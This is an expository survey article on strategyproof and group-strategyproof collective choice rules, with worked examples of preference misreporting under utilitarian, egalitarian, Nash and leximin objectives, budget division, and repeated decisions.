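# Strategyproofness and Group Strategyproofness of Welfare-Maximising Collective Choice

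## Misreporting, coalitions and welfare objectives

A procedure that turns several people's stated preferences into one decision is strategyproof if nobody can ever get an outcome she truly prefers by stating false preferences, whatever the others state. Group strategyproofness extends this requirement to people who agree on their false statements in advance. Economists and computer scientists study both properties in elections, the division of goods, the siting of public facilities and auctions. The properties matter a great deal for procedures that aim at the group's welfare, for example by picking the option with the highest total satisfaction, because the only evidence of anyone's satisfaction is her own report.

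In the underlying model, a finite set of people faces a set of possible outcomes. An outcome may be one restaurant, a committee of five, a point on a road, or a calendar with one event for each month. Each person has true preferences over the outcomes and submits a report, which may differ from them. A rule assigns exactly one outcome to every possible list of reports. Because outcomes can tie, the rule includes a tie-breaker, such as alphabetical order, which the organisers fix before anyone reports. Depending on the rule, people submit a full ranking, a number for each outcome, or an approval ballot. An approval ballot sorts the options into approved and not approved, and the person is treated as indifferent between options in the same class. People care only about the outcome. They attach no value to honesty and, unless stated otherwise, make no side payments to one another.

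### Four measures of welfare

Suppose each person's satisfaction with each outcome is a non-negative number. The total (or utilitarian) objective selects the outcome with the largest sum of satisfactions. The worst-off (or egalitarian) objective selects the outcome under which the least satisfied person is as satisfied as possible. Leximin does the same but breaks ties by the second-lowest satisfaction, then the third-lowest, and so on. Nash welfare is the product of the satisfactions. It is a compromise between the total and worst-off objectives, since the product grows with everyone's satisfaction but falls towards zero as any one person's satisfaction does.

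Ada, Ben and Cleo rate four options from 0 to 10:

| Option | Ada | Ben | Cleo | Sum | Lowest | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 9 | 9 | 1 | 19 | 1 | 81 |
| b | 8 | 6 | 2 | 16 | 2 | 96 |
| c | 3 | 3 | 6 | 12 | 3 | 54 |
| d | 3 | 4 | 4 | 11 | 3 | 48 |

The total objective selects a and Nash welfare selects b. Under the worst-off objective, c and d tie at 3, and alphabetical order breaks the tie in favour of c. Leximin instead compares the second-lowest satisfaction, which is 3 under c and 4 under d, so it selects d, although c has a larger sum and product.

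The gap between the objectives widens when a group makes many decisions. *Temporal Elections* (Elkind, Neoh and Teh, 2024) describes a population in which 51 per cent approve only option p at every decision and 49 per cent approve only q. The total objective selects p every time, so nearly half the population never gets an option it approves. The worst-off objective would split the decisions evenly.

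Some decisions distribute burdens, such as which street hosts a noisy festival. The total objective then minimises the sum of the costs, and the worst-off objective minimises the largest individual cost. Elkind, Neoh and Teh (2025) point out in *Not in My Backyard! Temporal Voting Over Public Chores* that Nash welfare has no counterpart here because it is ill-defined for negative satisfactions. For example, two people who each lose 5 would produce the same product as two people who each gain 5.

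With the ratings in the table above, someone can gain by lying under each of the four objectives. Under the total objective, Cleo gets option a, worth 1 to her. If she rates b at 10 instead of 2, its sum rises to 24, b wins, and she gets 2. Under Nash welfare, Ada can cut her rating of b from 8 to 1. Its product then falls to 12, and her favourite, a, wins. Under the worst-off objective or leximin, Ada can rate both c and d at 0. Option b then has the highest minimum, and she gets 8 instead of 3. This kind of lie is typical under the worst-off objective, where people gain by appearing less satisfied than they are. Cleo's lie depends on the form of the ballot. If the group chose one option by approval ballots, no single person could gain by lying under the total objective, because nobody can give more than one approval to an option she likes.

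### Single liars and coalitions

Let f be the rule, R the list of everyone's true preferences, and R′ the reported list when some people lie. Three properties of f differ in who can lie together and in what counts as a successful lie.

- *Strategyproof*: whenever R′ differs from R only in one person's entry, that person finds f(R) at least as good as f(R′).
- *Weakly group strategyproof*, or simply *group strategyproof*: whenever R′ differs from R only in the entries of a coalition, at least one member finds f(R) at least as good as f(R′). No joint lie makes every member strictly better off.
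- *Strongly group strategyproof*: whenever R′ differs from R only in the entries of a coalition and some member strictly prefers f(R′), another member strictly prefers f(R). No joint lie helps one member without hurting another.

"At least as good" always refers to the true preferences in R. The strong version implies the weak one, and the weak one implies strategyproofness because a coalition may have one member. Neither converse holds in general. Elkind and colleagues proved, for instance, that choosing the least-opposed project at each step of a series is strategyproof but not group strategyproof, though in some settings strategyproofness does imply group strategyproofness. The names vary between authors, which causes confusion. De, Panda and Pramanik (2026), in *Single-Peaked Domain Augmented with Complete Indifference*, use "group strategy-proof" without a qualifier for the strong version.

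Majority voting between two options satisfies the weak version but not the strong. Ada wants a pool, Ben wants a park, and Cleo is indifferent and says so. The pool and the park have one vote each, and the tie-breaking rule favours the park. No coalition can make all its members strictly better off, since everyone who strictly prefers the losing option already votes for it. Majority voting is therefore group strategyproof. But if Cleo falsely votes for the pool, the pool wins, Ada gains, and Cleo loses nothing, which violates the strong version.

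Ruling out such helpers leaves only rules that few groups would accept for ordinary decisions. Basile, Rao and Rao (2024), in *The character of non-manipulable collective choices between two alternatives*, restate a theorem of Barberà, Berga and Moreno for three or more people, each of whom may prefer either option or neither. If both options can win, a strongly group strategyproof rule must choose one particular option whenever at least one person prefers it. The theorem leaves the outcome open only when everybody is indifferent.

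With more than two options, an indifferent person can sometimes bring about an outcome that nobody else can. De and colleagues construct a rule for choosing the level of a public good between 0 and 1. If person 1 has a favourite level, the rule chooses it. If she is indifferent, the rule chooses 0 when person 2 prefers 0 to 1, and otherwise 1. The rule is weakly group strategyproof because person 1 either gets her favourite already or is indifferent, so she can never strictly gain, and person 2 alone can reach only 0 and 1, of which he already gets the one he prefers. But if person 1 is indifferent and person 2's favourite is 0.5, she can falsely name 0.5 as her own favourite, and he gets it while she loses nothing. *Fair Division Under Boolean Valuations* (2026) gives a similar example for the division of goods, in which a person who values nothing forms a coalition with one who loses out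 because a rival's desired bundle overlaps with hers, and strong group strategyproofness fails.

Whether a rule should withstand helpers depends on whether people would lie for a friend. Cleo has no reason of her own to lie, though she also has no reason to refuse a friend who asks. De and colleagues suggest a compromise on coalition size, guarding only against groups of at most two, because two people can coordinate far more easily than twenty.

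### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Michael Dummett and Robin Farquharson conjectured in 1961 that strategic voting is close to unavoidable. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved it independently in 1973 and 1975. Their theorem covers rules that always select a single outcome, where at least three outcomes can win and people may rank them in any way. Every such rule that is strategyproof is dictatorial, meaning that one fixed person's favourite wins whatever the others report.

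*Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, by Conitzer and Walsh, gives a small example in which a voter gains by misreporting her preferences. Three voters use plurality, under which the option with the most first places wins, and alphabetical order breaks ties. Voter 1 ranks a first and voter 2 ranks b first. Voter 3 prefers c to b and b to a. If she votes honestly, the three options tie and a, her least favourite, wins. If she puts b first, b wins.

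The proof in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) uses blocking coalitions. A coalition is blocking if, for every pair of options x and y, y cannot win when all members rank x above y. If the rule is strategyproof and every option wins for some list of reports, the whole group is a blocking coalition. The proof then shows that whenever a blocking coalition splits into two parts, one of them is also blocking, so repeated splitting leads to a single blocking person. No option can win if she ranks another above it, so her favourite always wins. The splitting step needs a third option, which is why majority voting between two options can be strategyproof without a dictator.

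Allowing lotteries does not help much. Gibbard showed in 1977 that every strategyproof random rule is a lottery over rules in which either at most one ballot matters or at most two options can ever win (Conitzer and Walsh also discuss this result). Returning a whole ranking does not help much either. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (Lederer, 2026) assumes that voters want the output ranking to disagree with their own on as few pairs as possible. It shows that, with five or more options and an even number of voters, no rule that treats voters equally and respects unanimous comparisons is strategyproof. According to Lederer, attempts to get round the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem have mostly produced stronger impossibilities, except for those that restrict preferences.

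Every positive result for a non-dictatorial rule that selects one of three or more outcomes therefore restricts preferences or adds payments. If people are choosing a tax rate, and each likes a rate less the further it is from her favourite in either direction, choosing the median favourite is strategyproof. Approval ballots allow only two levels of liking, so the rankings the theorem relies on never arise. Models with payments also restrict preferences, because everybody must prefer to pay less and, usually, each person's gain from an option must be measurable in money. A designer cannot impose these restrictions, because they describe what people want. Conitzer and Walsh observe that if the organisers reject ballots that break the assumed pattern, they merely force some voters to lie.

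### Lies that do not depend on knowing the others

Voter 3 needed to know, or at least suspect, how the other two would vote. In 2020 Peter Troyan and Thayer Morrill proposed a weaker requirement that ignores lies of that sort. A rule is not obviously manipulable if, across all possible reports by the others, no lie gives a person a better best case or a better worst case than honesty, judged by that person's true preferences. Strategyproofness compares honesty with the lie for each list of the others' reports, whereas this test compares only the best and worst cases. Troyan and Morrill proved that a lie has a better best or worst case exactly when a person who cannot reason through the possibilities one by one could still recognise it as profitable. *Non-Obvious Manipulability of the Rank-Minimizing Mechanism* (2022) uses this result to justify the definition.

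The plurality election passes because voter 3's lie, though profitable, is not obvious. Her best case is c whether she votes for c or for b, because the other two may both vote for c. Her worst case is a either way, because they may both vote for a.

Ikeda (2026), in *Worst-case Strategy-proofness*, regards the test as too weak for voting. Plurality passes it, and so does the Borda rule, which gives points by rank and has a reputation for being easy to manipulate. The test also assumes that voters know nothing about each other, although they learn a good deal from opinion polls. Ikeda's alternative requires honesty to be a person's best reply in every situation where it gives her the worst possible result. Plurality fails this stricter test in the three-voter election, because honesty gives voter 3 her worst result, a, when she would do better by voting for b. The objection has less force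 where people report without knowing anything about each other. *Obvious Group Manipulations and Top Trading Cycles* (2026) extends the original idea to coalitions.

### How hard it is to find a lie

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989), in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, studied rules that fail strategyproofness. They asked how much computation a voter who knows every other ballot needs to find a ballot that makes her candidate win. They gave a fast procedure for plurality, Borda and several other familiar rules, but proved the problem NP-complete for a scoring method close to one that chess federations use to break ties.

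The coalitional problem is to decide, given the ballots and a named coalition, whether a profitable coalitional manipulation exists, meaning a joint misreport that makes every member strictly better off. By convention, the coalition knows everyone else's reports. This assumption favours the coalition, which strengthens hardness results because the search is hard even with full information. It also makes easy cases less alarming, because a fast procedure is of limited use to a coalition that does not know the ballots. Strategyproofness needs no such assumption, because it covers every possible list of the others' reports.

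Computer scientists call a method fast if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a fast method can answer, and NP is the class in which every "yes" has a proof that a fast method can check. Whether a group can gain from a joint lie is usually an NP question, because the lie itself is the proof, and it can be checked by running the rule on the false reports and seeing whether every member does better. The NP-complete questions are the hardest in NP, in the sense that a fast method for one of them would yield a fast method for all of NP. Unless P equals NP, no fast method works in every case of an NP-complete question. Some cases may still be easy, and whether such hardness protects a real election is disputed.

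Checking whether a lie works is quick only if running the rule is quick. Twenty decisions with three options each allow about 3.5 billion combined outcomes. Under the total objective, the rule can treat each decision separately and pick the option with the most approvals. Under the worst-off objective, the decisions interact because a person who loses on one needs compensation on another, and finding the best combination is NP-hard. There is then no quick way to check a proposed lie, since the check must confirm that no other combination beats the one the liar hopes for. The problem is to decide whether there is a lie such that, for all rival outcomes, the liar's preferred outcome scores at least as well. Problems with this "there is … such that for all …" form make up the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, which most researchers believe to be harder than NP. Elkind and colleagues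 found both kinds of difficulty in one model of repeated decisions about burdens. When the rule minimises total cost, a coalition's search for a profitable lie is NP-complete. When it minimises the largest individual cost, even a single person's search is complete for the second level, so it is as hard as any problem there.

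## Choosing one option, or a lottery over options, from approval ballots

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not apply to approval ballots. The simplest rule for these ballots chooses the option with the most approvals and breaks ties by a fixed order. The winner is worth 1 to each voter who approves it and 0 to the others, so the rule maximises total satisfaction. It is also group strategyproof.

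To see why, suppose x wins when everybody is honest, but a coalition would like y to win instead. Every member must strictly gain, so every member approves y and does not approve x. No lie by the coalition can therefore add approvals to y or take any from x. Since x beat y on the honest ballots, by approvals or on the tie-break, x still beats y after any lie. Strategyproofness is the special case of a coalition with one member.

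Strong group strategyproofness fails, as in the vote on the pool and the park. If x and y tie for the most approvals and the fixed order favours x, a voter who approves both can make y win by leaving x off her ballot. She is no worse off, and a friend who approves y but not x is better off.

For a single winner, the other welfare objectives are also group strategyproof. When satisfaction is either 0 or 1, leximin picks the most approved option, because that option leaves the fewest people at 0. The worst-off objective and Nash welfare both score an option 1 if everyone approves it and 0 otherwise, so they pick a unanimously approved option if there is one, and otherwise whichever option comes first in the fixed order. Nobody wants to overturn a unanimous choice. If there is none, a coalition whose members all want y cannot make y unanimous, because they already approve it and somebody outside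 the coalition does not.

When an outcome can satisfy people to more than two degrees, maximising total satisfaction can be strategyproof while maximising the satisfaction of the worst-off person is not. Cohen, Dardilhac and colleagues (2022), in *Designing Strategyproof Election Systems with Score Voting*, report this difference for choosing several equally expensive projects. A similar difference arises with lotteries and shared budgets.

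### Two alternatives

With only two options, an approval ballot fully describes a person's preferences, since she prefers one, prefers the other, or is indifferent. Counting approvals is then majority voting, which is group strategyproof. Many other rules are too, such as building a pool only if at least two thirds of the voters prefer it to a park.

Basile and colleagues describe all group strategyproof rules for the case where only a or b can win, although people may also have opinions about other options. Suppose a wins, and some people then change their reports so that everyone who preferred a to b still does, and everyone who was indifferent between them either now prefers a or has left her ballot unchanged. If a always still wins after such a change, the rule is group strategyproof. The converse also holds if people's reports can occur in any combination.

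The words "changed nothing on her ballot" are needed because opinions about options that cannot win may still matter. In an example by Basile and colleagues, b wins if person 1 prefers b to a, or if she is indifferent between them but prefers c to both. Otherwise a wins. She can never gain by lying, because whenever she prefers one of a and b to the other, that one wins. But when she is indifferent between a and b, b wins if she approves only c, and a wins if she approves both a and b.

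Basile and colleagues also recall that strategyproofness implies group strategyproofness when finitely many people vote and a rule has at most three possible outcomes. A lottery rule can have many more than three outcomes, even with only three options.

### Dividing a budget or a probability

A single winner can leave a large minority with nothing. The group can instead divide something among the options, such as money, time or the probability of winning. Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2017), in *Fair mixing*, give the examples of a club scheduling its weekly meetings and a public television station dividing its broadcasting time between languages. Each option gets a share, and the shares add up to 1. A person's satisfaction is the total share of the options she approves.

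Four rules have received most of the attention.

- The *utilitarian* rule maximises total satisfaction by giving everything to the most approved option. Tied options get equal shares.
- The *conditional utilitarian* rule assigns each of the n people 1/n of the budget and spends it on the most approved of the options on her own ballot, again splitting ties equally.
- The *egalitarian* rule applies leximin to the satisfactions.
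- The *Nash* rule maximises their product.

The table applies them to five ballots from *Distribution Rules Under Dichotomous Preferences* (Brandt, Brandl and colleagues, 2021). Persons 1 to 5 approve {a, c}, {a, d}, {b, c}, {b, d} and {a}.

| Rule | a | b | c | d | Satisfaction of persons 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| Conditional utilitarian | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7, 0.7, 0.3, 0.3, 0.6 |
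| Egalitarian | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| Nash | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 |

The utilitarian rule gives persons 3 and 4 nothing. The conditional utilitarian rule gives them something but wastes part of the budget. If 0.1 moves from c to a and another 0.1 from d to b, person 5's satisfaction rises from 0.6 to 0.7 and nobody else's changes. A division is efficient if no other division makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. The utilitarian, egalitarian and Nash rules are always efficient.

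### Which rules a liar can exploit

The utilitarian rule is strategyproof, as Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong (2003) observed in *Collective Choice under Dichotomous Preferences*. A voter who lies can only withdraw approval from options she likes or approve options she dislikes. If a disliked option is among the winners, her lie may remove liked options from the tie or add disliked ones, but it cannot add a liked option that was behind. The fraction of winners she likes therefore never rises.

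The conditional utilitarian rule is strategyproof for nearly the same reason as the utilitarian rule. If a voter reports honestly, her own 1/n of the probability goes to options she likes, so lying cannot improve that part. Every other voter's 1/n goes to the most approved options on that voter's ballot, and the argument for the utilitarian rule applies to the options on that ballot.

However, neither rule is group strategyproof. Let Ada approve {a, b}, Ben {b, c} and Cleo {a, c}. Each option has two approvals, so both rules give each option one third, and everyone's satisfaction is 2/3. Now suppose Ada and Ben both report only {b}. The utilitarian rule gives b the whole budget, which raises their satisfaction to 1. The conditional utilitarian rule gives b two thirds and a and c one sixth each, which raises it to 5/6. This manipulation depends on splitting ties equally. If the utilitarian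 rule broke ties alphabetically, it would give a the whole budget, and Ada could not gain by joining Ben because her satisfaction would already be 1. Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin note that efficiency is incompatible with group versions of strategyproofness in their model, which excludes alphabetical tie-breaking because it requires a rule to treat all options alike.

Under the egalitarian rule, even a single voter can gain by lying. Suppose Ada approves {a, b}, Ben {a} and Cleo {c}. The rule gives b no probability, since a serves Ada equally well and Ben better, and gives a and c one half each. If Ada reports only {b}, no two ballots overlap and each option gets one third. Her true satisfaction, the total probability of a and b, rises from 1/2 to 2/3. She is free-riding on Ben, whose ballot secures a share for a without her help. This tactic also arises when a group makes several decisions.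 Ada gains nothing from this lie under the Nash rule, which gives a two thirds when ballots are honest because two people approve it. She therefore already has the 2/3 that the lie would bring her.

Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin showed that the egalitarian rule has a weaker property, which they call excludable strategyproofness. It means that nobody gains by lying if the organisers can keep people away from the options they claim to dislike, as a club can for its meetings and a broadcaster can for cable channels but not for ordinary aerial television. Ada would then enjoy only b, so her lie would leave her with 1/3 instead of 1/2. In general, any lie consists of adding disliked options to the ballot, dropping liked ones, or both. Under the egalitarian rule, adding a disliked option never raises a person's true satisfaction. Dropping a liked option may raise it, but the total share of the options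 still on the ballot never exceeds the person's honest satisfaction, so no lie helps when exclusion is possible.

The drawback of this protection is that the egalitarian rule ignores how many people cast the same ballot, so anyone whose ballot duplicates another can abstain without changing the result. Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin think the rule suits a club that must offer everybody some important training, but not a city budget, where the number of supporters should count.

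The Nash rule does take into account how many people approve each option, but it fails even excludable strategyproofness. A small example shows how it fails ordinary strategyproofness. Four people approve {a, d}, {a, c}, {b, c, d} and {b}. Every option has two approvals, so the four satisfactions add up to 2 however the budget is divided. Their product is largest when all four equal 1/2, which requires giving half to a and half to b. If the third person drops b from her ballot, the Nash rule gives each option a quarter. She likes three of the four options, so her satisfaction rises from 1/2 to 3/4.

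### The conflict between efficiency, strategyproofness and fairness

The utilitarian rule is efficient and strategyproof but can leave some people with zero satisfaction. The conditional utilitarian rule is strategyproof and fair but not efficient, while the egalitarian and Nash rules are efficient and fair but not strategyproof. Bogomolnaia and colleagues conjectured that no rule has all three properties, even if fairness means only *positive share*, the requirement that everyone's satisfaction exceed zero. They proved a weaker version that used a stronger fairness requirement. Brandl, Brandt, Peters and Stricker proved the conjecture in 2021, showing that it holds whenever there are at least four options and at least six people.

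The proof is short if the rule must also treat people alike and options alike. Slides for a later talk on the same result, *Distribution Rules Under Dichotomous Preferences* (Brandl, Brandt and colleagues, 2023), give a proof with only five people and four options. It uses the ballots {a}, {a, c}, {a, d}, {b, c} and {a, b}.

1. Swapping the names b and c produces the same collection of ballots, so b and c must get equal shares. The person who approves {b, c} needs a positive share, so both shares are positive.
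2. The person who approves {a, b} therefore has a satisfaction below 1, because c gets something.
3. Suppose she reports {b, d} instead. Now swapping c and d produces the same collection of ballots, so c and d get equal shares.
4. If those shares were positive, moving c's share to a and d's share to b would help the person who approves only a and hurt nobody. An efficient rule must therefore give c and d nothing.
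5. The whole budget goes to a and b, and the liar's true satisfaction is 1.

Bogomolnaia and colleagues asked whether the conflict depended on the reasonable requirement to treat all people alike and all options alike. The 2021 team removed that requirement using a SAT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions on true-or-false variables can all hold at once. Efficiency and positive share suit this method because they depend only on which options get a non-zero share. Strategyproofness also depends on the amounts, so the team replaced it with a weaker condition, that nobody whose satisfaction is below 1 can raise it to exactly 1 by lying. Every strategyproof rule meets this condition, so the resulting theorem also covers strategyproofness and is stronger than one that assumes it.

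The search was still too large, because six people with 15 possible ballots each produce about 11 million lists of ballots, and each list needs a variable for each of the 15 possible sets of funded options. Schmidtlein (2021), in lecture slides on *Distribution Rules Under Dichotomous Preferences*, explains how the team reduced it. They first assumed that the rule treats people alike and found a contradiction involving only 81 lists of ballots. They then dropped the assumption and searched only those lists and the ones obtained by exchanging ballots among the six people.

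The final proof uses 386 lists, and a patient reader can check it by hand. It begins with the list {b}, {c}, {a, b}, {a, c}, {b, d}, {c, d}. The first two people need b and c to have positive shares. Efficiency rules out funding both a and d, since moving equal amounts from them to b and c would help the first two people without hurting anyone else. The funded options must therefore be {b, c}, {a, b, c} or {b, c, d}. The proof changes one ballot at a time and works out what strategyproofness implies for each new list, until it returns to the first list and reaches a contradiction. One chain of 191 lists eliminates {b, c} and {a, b, c}, and another eliminates {b, c, d}.

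The theorem does not apply to small groups. Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin show that the conditional utilitarian rule is efficient, and so has all three properties, whenever there are at most four people or at most three options. It is also efficient if the options have a natural order and everyone approves an unbroken stretch of it, as when each member of a club is free for one continuous part of the day. For larger groups, they construct ballots for which another division would multiply everyone's satisfaction by about a third of the cube root of the number of people, or roughly tenfold for 27,000 people. In their simulations with few people, however, the loss of efficiency was consistently low.

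The conditional utilitarian rule also gives at least as much total satisfaction as *random priority*, an older strategyproof method. Random priority draws a random order of the people and lets each in turn narrow the choice to options she likes, skipping anyone who likes none of those left. Computing its exact shares is #P-complete, meaning as hard as counting the solutions of any NP problem, whereas the conditional utilitarian shares are quick to compute.

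An organisation that solves an optimisation problem often finds several equally good solutions, and it can choose among them by lottery so that each person affected has some chance of a solution she likes. *Fair integer programming under dichotomous and cardinal preferences* (2023) shows that the results on approval ballots also hold for such lotteries when people either like or dislike each solution.

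### How much a lie can gain

If efficient and fair rules must reward some lies, they can still be compared by how much they reward them. *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division* (Aziz, Lederer and Vollen, 2026) does this with the *incentive ratio*, the largest factor by which anyone can multiply her true satisfaction by lying. A strategyproof rule has a ratio of 1. The Nash rule has a ratio of 2, while the egalitarian rule's ratio grows in proportion to the number of options.

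The proof for the Nash rule takes, for each of the n people, the ratio of her true satisfaction after one voter lies to her satisfaction when that voter is honest. These ratios add up to at most n, since otherwise moving slightly from the honest division towards the one after the lie would raise the product of satisfactions, which the honest division already maximises. Adding one voter, whatever she reports, lowers the product of the other people's satisfactions by at most a factor of e, about 2.72. The ratios of the n − 1 others therefore multiply to at least 1/e. Numbers with that product add up to more than n − 2, so the liar's own ratio is less than 2.

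The argument extends to coalitions, so under the Nash rule no joint lie can more than double every member's satisfaction. The bound also holds when people report more than approvals, if their satisfaction is a concave function of the division, meaning that the average of two divisions is worth at least the average of their values.

Changing the objective does not bring the ratio below 2 unless the new objective is the plain total. The four-person example extends to 2k people with options a, b and c₁ to c_k. The first k people approve a and all but one of the c options, each leaving out a different one. Another k − 1 people approve only b, and the last person approves b and every c option. Each option again has k approvals, so any objective that adds up a strictly concave function of satisfaction gives everyone exactly 1/2. If the last person drops b from her ballot, the rule must treat a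 and all the c options equally. She dislikes only a, whose share is now at most 1/(k + 1), so her satisfaction approaches 1 as k grows. This holds even for an objective close to the plain total, such as the sum of each person's satisfaction raised to the power 0.99. Brandl and colleagues cite a 2002 result of Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong that the utilitarian rule is the only strategyproof rule among those that maximise a sum of some function of each person's satisfaction.

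Other efficient rules do no better if they are fair to groups. Aziz, Lederer and Vollen prove that every efficient rule that satisfies *group fair share* and three mild conditions, such as treating people alike, has an incentive ratio of at least 2. Group fair share requires that options approved by at least one member of a group get, in total, a share at least as large as the group's share of the population. The 2021 team had designed such a rule, which gradually raises the weight of people whose part of the budget is still unspent. Under this rule, unlike the Nash rule, an extra approval never reduces an option's share, but the incentive ratio grows in proportion to the number of people.

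A guarantee that lying can at most double a voter's satisfaction is weak for someone who expects 1/2, because lying could still raise it to 1, the maximum. Aziz, Lederer and Vollen argue that a low ratio may be enough in practice, since a liar must learn the other ballots and work out a useful lie, and this effort may outweigh her gain. Their experiments with randomly generated ballots partly support them. Under the Nash rule, somebody could profit from lying in almost every case, but the gains were never large. Under the egalitarian rule, profitable lies were about as common, but the gains were much larger.

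## Many decisions at once: maximising total satisfaction

A town that plans one public event for each month of the year makes twelve choices at once. Elkind and colleagues model such plans as a series of rounds. Each person submits an approval ballot for every round before the rule makes any choice, and her ballots may differ from round to round. The rule then chooses exactly one option in each round, and it may choose the same option more than once. A person's satisfaction is the number of rounds in which the rule chooses an option she approves.

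When the options are burdens, such as noisy festivals, Elkind and colleagues have each person list the options she opposes in each round. Her dissatisfaction is the number of rounds in which the rule chooses one of them. Opposing some options is equivalent to approving the rest, so her dissatisfaction is the number of rounds minus her satisfaction. The outcome with the largest total satisfaction therefore has the smallest total dissatisfaction, and a lie that benefits a person with one kind of ballot also benefits her with the other.

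The two kinds of ballot differ in how bad they make a second-best outcome look. Suppose the best outcome satisfies everybody in 95 of 100 rounds and another satisfies everybody in 50. The second is about half as good when measured by satisfaction, but ten times as bad when measured by dissatisfaction, because it leaves voters dissatisfied in 50 rounds rather than 5. This difference matters for approximate methods but doesn't affect whether a voter can gain by lying.

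### Why one person cannot gain

Each choice adds one unit of satisfaction for every person who approves it and does not limit the choices in other rounds. The rule therefore maximises the total by picking the most approved option, or the least opposed burden, in every round. *The Price of Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting* (Teh, 2026) uses the resulting plan as the benchmark for measuring how much satisfaction a group gives up when it protects minorities.

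Elkind and colleagues proved that this rule is strategyproof if a fixed order breaks ties. A person's ballot for a round affects only the choice in that round. Each round is an ordinary approval election, which is strategyproof, so no lie can raise her satisfaction in any round, and therefore none can raise her total.

Strategyproofness can fail if ties are not broken in a fixed order. Suppose the rule still maximises the total but breaks ties in favour of whoever appears less satisfied in the other rounds. In round 1, Ada, Ben and Cleo all approve p. In round 2, Ada approves only a, Ben approves only b, and Cleo approves neither. Ada and Ben each appear to have one satisfying round already, and a further tie-break favours Ben, so b wins. If Ada leaves p off her ballot in round 1, p still wins with two approvals, but she now appears to have no satisfying round, so the rule chooses a. Her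 true satisfaction rises from 1 to 2 through free-riding, although the rule maximised the reported total both times.

Any rule that compensates people for earlier losses gives them an incentive to tell the same lie, but groups have good reason to want such a rule. Elkind and colleagues describe a group in which 55 per cent like only Asian food, 25 per cent only European, 10 per cent only Oceanic and 10 per cent only South American. Over 40 meals, maximising total satisfaction means choosing an Asian restaurant every time, and the average person enjoys 22 meals. A proportional plan would have 22 Asian meals, 10 European, 4 Oceanic and 4 South American. Everybody would enjoy some meals, but the average would fall to 15.4.

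*Online Temporal Voting* (Borodin and Lueger, 2026) examines rules that make such corrections while deciding each round without knowledge of later ones. Under several of these rules, lying about a round cannot raise the liar's satisfaction in that round, but it can still raise it in later rounds, as Ada's lie does. Giving people unequal weights is harmless if the weights are fixed in advance, because each round is then still a separate election. Borodin and Lueger also found a fully strategyproof rule, called Serial Dictator, that comes close to proportional representation when there are many rounds. For a group that makes up a fifth of the voters and agrees in half of the rounds, their target is an outcome that pleases at least one member in about a tenth of all rounds. Serial Dictator misses such targets by at most a constant number of rounds, which matters less as the series gets longer.

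Nobody has yet described every strategyproof rule for this model, but *Group Manipulation in Judgment Aggregation* (Botan, Novaro and Endriss, 2016) gives a partial answer for rounds with two options. It studies groups that accept or reject several propositions, where each person has a view on every proposition and wants the outcome to match her views on as many as possible. This is the round-by-round model with each proposition as a round, two options and no indifference. Among rules that treat all propositions alike and do not favour acceptance over rejection, a rule is strategyproof exactly when it decides each proposition from the votes on that proposition alone and extra support never makes a winning side lose.

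### Three people who gain together

No individual can gain by lying under this rule, but a coalition can. In an example by Elkind and colleagues, five people face the same two burdensome projects, p1 and p2, in each of three rounds.

| Person | Honest ballots | Ballots in the joint lie | True cost if all are honest | True cost after the lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opposes p1 in round 1 | Opposes p1 in every round | 1 | 0 |
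| 2 | Opposes p1 in round 2 | Opposes p1 in every round | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | Opposes p1 in round 3 | Opposes p1 in every round | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | Opposes p2 in every round | Unchanged | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | Opposes p2 in every round | Unchanged | 0 | 3 |
| Total | | | 3 | 6 |

When everyone votes honestly, one person opposes p1 in each round and two people oppose p2, so the rule chooses p1 all three times. Persons 1, 2 and 3 each get an outcome they oppose once. If all three claim to oppose p1 in every round, p1 has three opponents each time and p2 has two, so the rule chooses p2 all three times. Persons 1, 2 and 3 then never get an outcome they oppose, but persons 4 and 5 get one in every round. Summed over everyone, the number of opposed outcomes doubles from three to six.

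There are no ties before or after the lie, so any rule that always minimises the reported total must choose p1 throughout before the lie and p2 throughout after it, however it breaks ties. Randomising over the cost-minimising outcomes does not help either, because there is only one in each case. The failure therefore comes from the total objective itself, however the rule is implemented.

Such a coalition could not form in a single round. Persons 2 and 3 are indifferent in round 1, so they could help person 1 but would gain nothing themselves, and their help would violate only strong group strategyproofness. With three rounds, person 1 can help them in return in rounds 2 and 3, which leaves everybody in the coalition strictly better off.

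Two people can do the same if the tie-breaking rule suits them. Suppose Ada opposes p1 only in round 1, Ben opposes p1 only in round 2, and Cleo opposes p2 in both. Each project has one opponent in each round, and the tie-breaking rule favours p1. If Ada and Ben both claim to oppose p1 in both rounds, p2 wins twice and each of their costs falls from 1 to 0. With three people lying, no tie is needed. It takes two extra opponents to turn a project that was strictly ahead into one that is strictly behind, and each indifferent helper can add only one.

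A coalition that lies can never raise true total satisfaction, because the honest outcome already maximises it. Outsiders therefore lose at least as much as the coalition gains. In the five-person example, the coalition gains 3 and the outsiders lose 6.

### Vote trading

Persons 1, 2 and 3 are trading votes, as legislators do when one supports another's bill in return for support on her own. Each loses nothing by giving away her votes, because she does so only in rounds where she is indifferent. In many real trades, people give up something they want to get something they want more.

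If two people have a strict view on every round and each round offers two options, they can never both gain from a trade. On rounds where they agree, both already vote for the option they prefer, so they cannot move the outcome towards it. On rounds where they disagree, any change in the outcome helps one and hurts the other by the same amount. Ada's net gain over all rounds is therefore at most Ben's net loss. Botan and colleagues proved this for the propositions they study, and they point out that the argument relies on every proposition counting equally.

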